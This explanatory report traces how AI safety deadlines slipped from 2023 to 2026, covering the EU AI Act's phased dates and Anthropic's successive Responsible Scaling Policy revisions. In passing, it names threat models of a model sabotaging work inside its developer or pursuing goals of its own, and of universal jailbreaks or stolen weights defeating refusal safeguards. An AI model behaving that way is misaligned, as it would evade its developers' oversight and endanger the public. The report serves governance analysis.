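# Postponed AI Safety and Regulatory Deadlines, 2023 to 2025

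## What counts as a safety deadline, and how one can slip

In AI governance, a safety deadline is a time limit on work meant to reduce the risks of AI systems. The work may be testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, writing a technical standard or obeying a new legal duty. Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies and governments set many such deadlines, then missed, changed or dropped a good number of them. This record bears on the dispute over halt provisions, which are rules that stop AI training or deployment once a stated condition holds or a stated date passes. Some people who worry about advanced AI want these rules, but a halt provision does little if the people it binds rewrite it as the date approaches.

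Most of the deadlines come from AI developers' own policies or from the European Union's AI Act, and the two work quite differently.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says what safeguards it will require for dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

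A safety deadline has a conditional promise at its core. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, gave the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. The frameworks call X a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

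Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (say, greater than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

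Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder than defining the threshold. A direct test would have novices build weapons with the model's help, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot help a novice build a weapon, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Some frameworks therefore leave a buffer by triggering the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

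A pause clause sets out what happens if the safeguards are not ready. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has an unusually plain one. If the company cannot reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, it must restrict deployment, and if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had a provision for updating the policy.

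Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" letting a developer stop complying if a rival that had not made the commitments came close to building more capable models. This is a competitor clause, meaning a provision that makes a developer's safety duties depend on what its rivals do.

A pause clause sets a deadline, though normally without a date. The developer must have its safeguards ready by the time a model reaches the threshold, and nobody knows beforehand when that will be. The deadline is demanding because faster progress brings it closer.

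### The phases of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's deadlines are calendar dates. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later, on dates that differ by group. In the original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces under *Article 113*, the bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks (large language models are an example), applied from 2 August 2025. The general application date was 2 August 2026, which covered most high-risk AI systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they are used in listed sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, or as safety parts of regulated products. The product group had until 2 August 2027. The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the dates for the sensitive-area and product groups to 2 December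 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

*Recital 179* of the Act's preamble explains the order of the deadlines. The bans came early because the risks were unacceptable. The rules on governance applied a year before the main duties because regulators and the bodies that check products had to be working by then. Codes of practice for general-purpose models were due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties they were meant to help companies meet. These are preparatory deadlines, by which standards, guidance or authorities must exist so that a later duty can work. Preparation for the high-risk rules also depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose followers are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has said that phasing also lets regulators learn from the first rules before they apply the rest.

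A weakness of this design is that if the preparation runs late, companies face a duty without the tools to meet it, and so have a reasonable argument for postponing the duty too.

A rule can also apply before it is enforced. In the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models start on 2 August 2025 and their enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. For a year a company could break those rules without facing the Commission's enforcement powers, so a claim that a deadline "held" is unclear unless the writer specifies which of the two dates they mean.

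### Four kinds of time limit

The simplest deadline is a calendar date, such as 2 February 2025 for the AI Act's first bans. Everyone knows the date in advance and can see whether the work was finished by then.

Other deadlines depend on an event, such as a promise to finish a test "before we train the next model." California's Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers, requires a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to halt further development if its tests for dangerous capabilities were not ready when its models passed a set benchmark score. A developer cannot miss such a deadline just because time passes, but it controls when the event happens and often has some say over what counts as the event. Magic, for example, kept the right to raise the score with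 its board's approval.

A repeating schedule requires the same work at regular intervals. Microsoft's framework includes a first-stage capability check at least every six months. The South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance rises sixfold. Anthropic also has a testing interval. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, so the interval can be longer than three months.

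The last kind of deadline limits how long a decision may take. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must submit a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to answer. If the authority doesn't answer in time, the test is considered approved. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company must keep waiting for authorisation.

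### Five ways a limit can slip

A deadline is *missed* when it passes with the work unfinished and the text that set it unchanged. This happened to some of the preparatory work for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that the standards and the national authorities were both put in place late.

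A deadline is *moved* when those in charge set a later date and keep the duty. The Omnibus did this to the high-risk rules, so the law firm CMS, in *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026), told companies not to treat the change as a general pause. If a deadline depends on an event, redefining the event has the same effect as moving a date. Magic, for example, would have given itself more time if it had raised the benchmark score that its deadline depended on.

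A deadline is *made conditional* when the duty comes to depend on some further step. The Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus, in November 2025, would have started the compliance period for high-risk systems only after the Commission confirmed that adequate support for compliance was available. Companies would then have had 6 months for systems in the listed sensitive areas and 12 months for those in regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. The enacted law has fixed dates instead.

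A deadline is *narrowed* when its date stays the same but the duty shrinks. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies that build or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Narrowing is the easiest kind of slip to overlook, because anyone who checked only the dates would count the literacy duty as a success.

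A deadline is *removed* when the duty and its date both disappear. Clear examples are less common than one might expect, because something weaker often replaces the duty. For example, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to set a binding template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk systems already on the market. Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, replaces it.

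One deadline can go through several of these in turn, and a miss early in a chain often leads to a move further along.

### Defaults

The default is what happens if the deadline arrives and nobody has acted. It probably matters more than the date, because institutions often fail to act when they disagree, run short of staff, or turn to something more urgent.

Two laws can impose the same duty with the same target date, yet one will probably be much easier to delay. If the duty begins on 1 January unless the legislature votes to postpone it, opponents must draft a bill, find a majority and defend the delay in public before that date, and a deadlocked legislature leaves the deadline in place. If the duty begins on 1 January only if a regulator has certified that the standards are ready, a slow or underfunded regulator can delay it without opponents doing anything.

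The original AI Act set an "unless" deadline. The main high-risk duties would apply on 2 August 2026 unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed a new law to stop them. They did, and it took effect on 27 July. The Commission's conditional proposal would have made this an "only if" deadline, but with long-stop dates. The duties would have begun by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, even without a Commission decision, so the deadline would have become an "unless" again at the end of the delay. Article 60 contains both defaults in one clause, since after 30 days without a reply a test can go ahead in one country but is held up in another.

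Company frameworks vary in the same way, though their wording makes this hard to see. Microsoft promises to pause if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, so work continues until someone at Microsoft makes that finding. Magic promises to stop if its models have passed the benchmark score and the tests are not finished. An overworked safety team would therefore delay a pause at Microsoft but trigger one at Magic.

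How firmly a default holds depends on who can change it. Changing the AI Act took two EU institutions and a published regulation. To change Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose the change, and the board must approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. SB 53 makes changes slightly harder by requiring a large developer to publish any material modification and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer can still make them. A company's promise to halt by default therefore lasts only until its leadership, which would bear the consequences of halting, decides to change it.

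### How far the evidence reaches

No coordinated halt on AI development was in force in these years, though the idea had been proposed. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, for instance, calls for the most powerful nations to sign up to commitments that take effect when AI systems reach dangerous capabilities. So there is no direct record of how governments or companies behave when a halt falls due, only of how they handled lesser duties, most of which would have been far easier to meet than stopping work. Actors who postpone easier duties seem unlikely to keep harder ones, but a halt that bound every rival at once would remove the most common excuse for delay, the fear of falling behind. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warns that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would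 need regulation and probably international coordination.

The main cases were also chosen because they slipped, so they can show how deadlines fail but not how often. Slippage is common well outside AI. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, cites data showing that US federal agencies missed over 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total. Sylvester's opening example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, on standards for identity cards, whose enforcement date had been pushed back to 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original compliance deadline. These figures concern agencies that Congress had required to act, so they are a fairer comparison for the AI Act's late standards than for a company's promise about its own models. Even so, a missed date in AI policy is weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI. Scholars were slow to study deadlines in general. Gersen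 and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines In Administrative Law*, remarked that surprisingly little research on how politicians control agencies had examined control over timing.

A revision may also improve the rule. Karnofsky described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) also argued that releasing early and iterating may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. On that view, a framework that never changed would be worrying. Microsoft's framework recognizes that advances in the science may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones.

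But a company backing away from a commitment can give the same explanation. Timing helps somewhat to tell the two cases apart, because a developer gains less by rewriting a safeguard long before any model needs it than by rewriting it when a finished model is waiting for release. It helps more to look at what replaced the old duty and whether the replacement would still stop the developer from doing anything.

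## Anthropic's testing schedule and safety-level definitions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy many times and keeps the old versions online, so readers can compare how each commitment changed. The best known commitment was to pause if safeguards were not ready, which Anthropic replaced in 2026. Anthropic had earlier changed some smaller commitments with clearer time limits, on how often to test models, when to define the next level of safeguards, and how secure a model's weights had to be once the model became dangerous enough.

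The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and its contemporaries. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two, and they did so after twenty months.

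### The testing interval

Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a developer would have needed to train an equally good model if training methods had not improved. If a company doubles the computing it uses and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each unit, its effective compute rises fourfold and tests are due.

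Anthropic based the fourfold figure on a safety margin. It designed its tests to trigger below the level of ability that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests in one round could use four times as much effective compute by the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level, so training could continue during testing. The three-month rule covered improvements from fine-tuning and better software tools, which can make a model more capable after its main training has ended and which a measure of training compute may not capture.

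Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the calendar trigger to six months.

How much testing this removed depends on how fast models were improving. The table below assumes that each round of tests restarts both counts. The 35-fold row uses Anthropic's rough estimate of yearly progress from 2018 to 2024, which is the product of growth in computing (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements made after training (3-fold). Without the improvements made after training, the estimate is about 12-fold.

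| Yearly growth in effective compute | Test rounds a year, version 1.0 | Test rounds a year, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| 12-fold | 4 | 2 |
| 35-fold | 4 | about 2.6 |
| 256-fold | 4 | 4 |

At 35-fold growth, effective compute takes about 4.7 months to rise fourfold. The three-month limit would always have arrived before that, whereas the six-month limit arrives after it. The two versions require the same amount of testing only if effective compute rises fourfold every three months, which comes to 256-fold a year. If it rises 16-fold a year or less, version 2.0 requires half as many rounds. (One could also read version 1.0 as requiring separate rounds for the two triggers, which would make six or seven a year at 35-fold growth. Anthropic later conceded that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous.)

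Anthropic had already missed the three-month limit before changing it, finishing its latest round of tests three days late. With version 2.0, the company released a list of its own lapses, which is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. In the changelog, it added that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

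Missing a quarterly deadline by three days is trivial. The explanation for the longer interval is believable because another lapse on the list supports it. Some tests were run without basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one, or having the model reason in steps. Omitting these can make a model look safer than it is, and four poor tests a year may well be less useful than two good ones.

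Still, Anthropic could have kept a light check every quarter and run the thorough one twice a year. Version 2.0 includes short preliminary assessments, but Anthropic promised only to do them "routinely". The new version also loosened the deadline for finishing. Testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" end within about a month of the trigger, so a three-day delay would be unlikely to break the rule.

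Anthropic missed this limit by three days and later extended it by three months. The timing gives little reason for suspicion, because the company still placed all its models at ASL-2 in October 2024.

### The other lapses on Anthropic's list

The loss of the sixfold buffer probably matters more than the extra three months. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from the dangerous level. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round. This was honest about the state of the science, but version 2.0 kept the fourfold testing interval, which Anthropic had originally considered safe because it was smaller than the sixfold buffer.

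The remaining lapse concerned the tests for autonomy. Version 1.0 listed five placeholder tasks, one of which was to retrain an open-source model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday. A model that passed at least half of the tasks would need ASL-3 safeguards, and one success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic had switched to what it considered stronger tests without amending the policy, although the text could be read as requiring an amendment. Version 2.0 then narrowed the obligation by making the same level of autonomy a "checkpoint" that called for further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that this level warranted ASL-3 safeguards.

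Anthropic concluded that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, and that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Its remedy for the missing elicitation techniques was better tracking, while the remedies for the other three lapses all included looser wording. In the same revision, Anthropic added some outside scrutiny by promising to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year. It also deserves credit for publishing the list, because an outsider would have had almost no chance of discovering a three-day delay in an internal test.

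### Defining ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3

Version 1.0 left ASL-4 undefined because Anthropic thought that any definition written in 2023 would soon be out of date. Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. The deadline would arrive when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic could not then train that model further until it had defined ASL-4 capabilities and had tests for their warning signs. Without those tests, a company training an ASL-3 model might not notice that the model had become more capable than expected.

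A year later the ASL-4 thresholds were still "forthcoming". In version 2.0 Anthropic committed to using those thresholds to assess any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before deployment, which comes after training.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would cross if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 safeguards and left their description to "a future update". It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model that could dramatically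 speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company thought the promise added needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It would describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it.

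This reason has some merit. The two research thresholds, for example, are numbered 4 and 5 but require ASL-3 and ASL-4 security respectively, so the old system of matching levels no longer fitted the policy. The problem is the lost lead time. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would have to make theft prohibitively costly even for a state, and that achieving this would take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". Under the replacement, Anthropic could describe the safeguards the day before training began, too late for anyone to spend years planning for them.

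Few people outside the company seem to have noticed the change until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, compared the 2023 promise with the current policy and reported no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, citing the approval process involving its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

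The newsletter also questioned how openly Anthropic had made the change. Anthropic's web page of updates mentioned the new promise to reconsider its thresholds but not the promise it replaced. The newsletter had to qualify its criticism because the removal did appear in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page, though only a determined reader would look there.

Whether Anthropic met the duty before dropping it depends on which sentence of version 1.0 is read as the promise. The more specific wording covered ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests. By the end of March 2025, Anthropic had defined the capabilities, but only at a high level. The policy contained no detailed tests for them, which was Obsolete's main complaint. Anthropic must have had some tests in practice, because its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had ruled out the need for ASL-4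 safeguards for Opus 4. Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and it used the term ASL mainly to mean a set of safeguards. It did not meet that broader promise, because it had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

One reader of the Obsolete article wondered whether the duty had fallen due. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had not technically broken its commitment. But the 2023 deadline depended on the ASL-3 tests triggering, and Anthropic had designed them to trigger before a model reached the threshold, so the duty could have fallen due anyway. Version 2.0 had replaced the fixed tests with an overall case about each model, so it is no longer possible to say whether Opus 4 would have triggered them.

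I̶n any event, Anthropic removed the duty 52 days before it released the first model to which it would have applied.

Anthropic did not publish the future update either. The next version of the policy after May 2025 was a complete rewrite in February 2026. In the current policy, Anthropic applies the ASL labels only to safeguards it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid.

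### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

The third duty was to protect model weights from theft. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to ASL-3 security that would make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and possible for states only at significant expense. Version 2.0 no longer covered state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The company still promised controls against most of the risk from its own employees, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

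On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic widened that exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, a term it defined by access rather than by skill or training. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Only basic insiders, who have no standing access and cannot request temporary access, remained within the standard. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

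Eight days later it activated ASL-3. The announcement, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, carries the date 22 May 2025.

Anthropic justified the exclusion by considering how a catastrophe would happen. For weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, was a more likely cause of this than theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the overall risk much. For a model able to automate junior research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require theft.

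Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the next day in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that a company should not lower its standard at the last minute to meet it. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the standard no longer covers what such an employee can do, it is doubtful that Anthropic is well protected against organised cybercrime, which the standard still covers.

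Greenblatt also disputed the threat models, arguing that thieves might want a valuable model for commercial reasons and end up spreading it widely. He added that a model that could automate research would help a less careful or hostile developer advance faster, and that ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the ASL-4 thresholds. This second risk has become less hypothetical, as Anthropic was reporting by February 2026 that the research threshold had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

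Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons, and Greenblatt was partly sympathetic to it. The objection seems stronger on research, because Anthropic addressed what the model might do inside the company but said little about what a thief might do with it. Anthropic's practice was also somewhat better than its written standard. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expired. These controls constrained the same employees whom the footnote excludes, and made a single hijacked account less useful to a hacker.

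The public record does not establish whether Anthropic was complying with its policy just before the change. The policy required ASL-3 security, or equivalent interim measures, once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt suspected that the measures then in place met the new standard but not the old one, because Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to change the standard. Greenblatt acknowledged that there are innocent explanations. Anthropic might, for example, have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep.

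The dispute continued after the wording changed. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the standard still covers corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The footnote leaves open whether employees of Anthropic's cloud providers count as insiders, and therefore whether the exclusion applies to them.

Anthropic narrowed this duty when a finished model was about to be released, which makes its timing the worst of the cases here. In 2026, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly giving up a commitment was better than silently changing the policy right before a release.

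### The activation of ASL-3

The activation itself still counts as a kept commitment. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them, as the policy required, because it could not show that they were unnecessary.

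Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to detect a theft. Anthropic also placed classifiers, which are separate AI models, on the inputs and outputs of Opus 4 to block help with biological weapons. The classifiers add computing costs and sometimes block legitimate users. In its policy, Anthropic had expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent.

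Anthropic had seen signs of progress in the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and decided to build the safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them, so it could release Opus 4 and activate ASL-3 on the same day. The commitment took money and effort, but unlike a halt provision, it did not force Anthropic to hold back a finished model.

Anthropic also kept the safeguards when it rewrote the policy in 2026. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

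## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its replacement in 2026

In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped the promise that had backed its ASL-3 safeguards. Since September 2023 it had promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Since 24 February 2026 it has promised to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

### The clause of 2023

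In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

The clause applied when a model in training triggered the tests for dangerous capabilities at the next level. If the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and keep training. If they weren't, it would stop training and check whether the tests had been too cautious. If they had been, it would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed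 the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

A pause would therefore last until the safeguards were ready, which might take weeks for a measure that was nearly finished or years for one that needed new research. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and planned to keep serving customers with its existing models during it. Its governance commitments in version 3.0 do not include such financial planning.

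Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, decided whether a result was a false alarm, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors. The policy gave no regulator, court or auditor the power to order a pause or to punish Anthropic for not pausing. Outsiders could complain, but they relied mostly on information Anthropic had chosen to disclose.

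The board could amend the policy without the Trust's consent, as long as it consulted the Trust and Anthropic recorded the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. It could imagine "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. But nothing limited what the board could change through the ordinary amendment process, and in 2026 the board used that process to remove the clause without an emergency.

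Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. It also welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said Anthropic was adopting its own unilaterally.

The treatment of rivals changed earlier than the clause did. In 2023 Anthropic refused to judge its models against other companies' models. If theirs posed a catastrophic risk, a footnote explained, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to". A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic added a competitor clause, again in a footnote. As Zvi quotes it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own part in it, and invest significantly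 in persuading the US government to act. GovAI concluded that this had made all the commitments conditional in principle. (OpenAI's framework has had a competitor clause of its own since 2025.)

### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic built version 3.0 around a table of dangerous capabilities. For each one, the table lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures and says it will campaign for them, but it won't commit to following them alone.

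The columns are similar for some capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections for models that could do this, and expects those protections to meet the industry standard. The columns differ much more for models that could automate AI research. The industry column includes security that would defeat well-resourced state attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and controls that would hold against a developer's own chief executive. Anthropic's column lists ambitious research projects on security, full logs of its critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave, but does not specify a level of security. The old policy had required at least ASL-4 security for these models, which GovAI equates with RAND's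 level 4.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, with target dates, for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress on them openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

Anthropic has met several of its goals. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects and finished an internal report on how the length of time it keeps data affects its safeguards. A harder goal was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI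 Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027.

These are real deadlines, and Anthropic beat at least one by almost three months. But it picked goals it thought it could reach, and none required it to hold back a model. They are better evidence that a company can finish research projects on schedule than that it would stop when told to.

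The other new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public, and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain how each kind of catastrophe could happen, how its safeguards address it, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

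A Risk Report has no automatic consequence, however, so Anthropic can report that the risk is high and still release the model. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and was too heavily redacted for readers to judge it themselves. GovAI still considered the reports a real advance, partly because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But it also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

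### When Anthropic must still delay

The policy's remaining promises to delay, in Appendix A, apply only once a "highly capable" model exists or is coming soon. A model is "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The table shows what happens in three situations.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
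| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Yes | When Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Yes, if Anthropic's safety is worse than theirs | When Anthropic matches them |
| A rival is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | No | |

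When Anthropic leads, its duty to delay lasts only as long as it considers its lead significant. For example, it might finish a highly capable model in March, be unable to show that the model is safe, and have clear evidence that its nearest rival is nine months behind. It would then have to delay. By September the rival might be perhaps three months behind, and Anthropic might no longer consider its lead significant. The duty would then lapse, even if the safety problem were unchanged. A rival that speeds up would shorten the delay, so Anthropic's competitors in effect set its end date.

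The case in which the rivals are careful is less likely to arise, because it requires all of them to be careful. If three companies have highly capable models and only two can show that the risk is contained, Anthropic has no obligation under this case. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about safeguards that its rivals may prefer to keep secret.

Most of the time, neither condition is likely to hold. Several developers will probably be within months of each other, at least one will have doubtful safeguards, and outsiders will know little about its unreleased models. In the appendix, Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. When neither condition holds, it must still keep its ASL-3 protections, publish its Risk Reports and explain how its rivals affected its decision. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard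 that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything meanwhile.

The default has thus reversed. Under version 2, Anthropic had to meet a high standard unless it invoked the competitor clause, which meant admitting publicly that AI had become dangerous. Now it has to delay only if it finds that one of two rather demanding conditions is true. Missing information therefore favours going on, whereas it used to favour stopping. Zvi also noticed that Anthropic might now be the first company to cross a dangerous threshold. The old footnote applied only when another company was about to cross it.

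### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Some amendments strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July, required Anthropic to give completely unredacted reports to at least 200 staff, down from everyone with regular clearance, and to disclose each time it redacts the public version.

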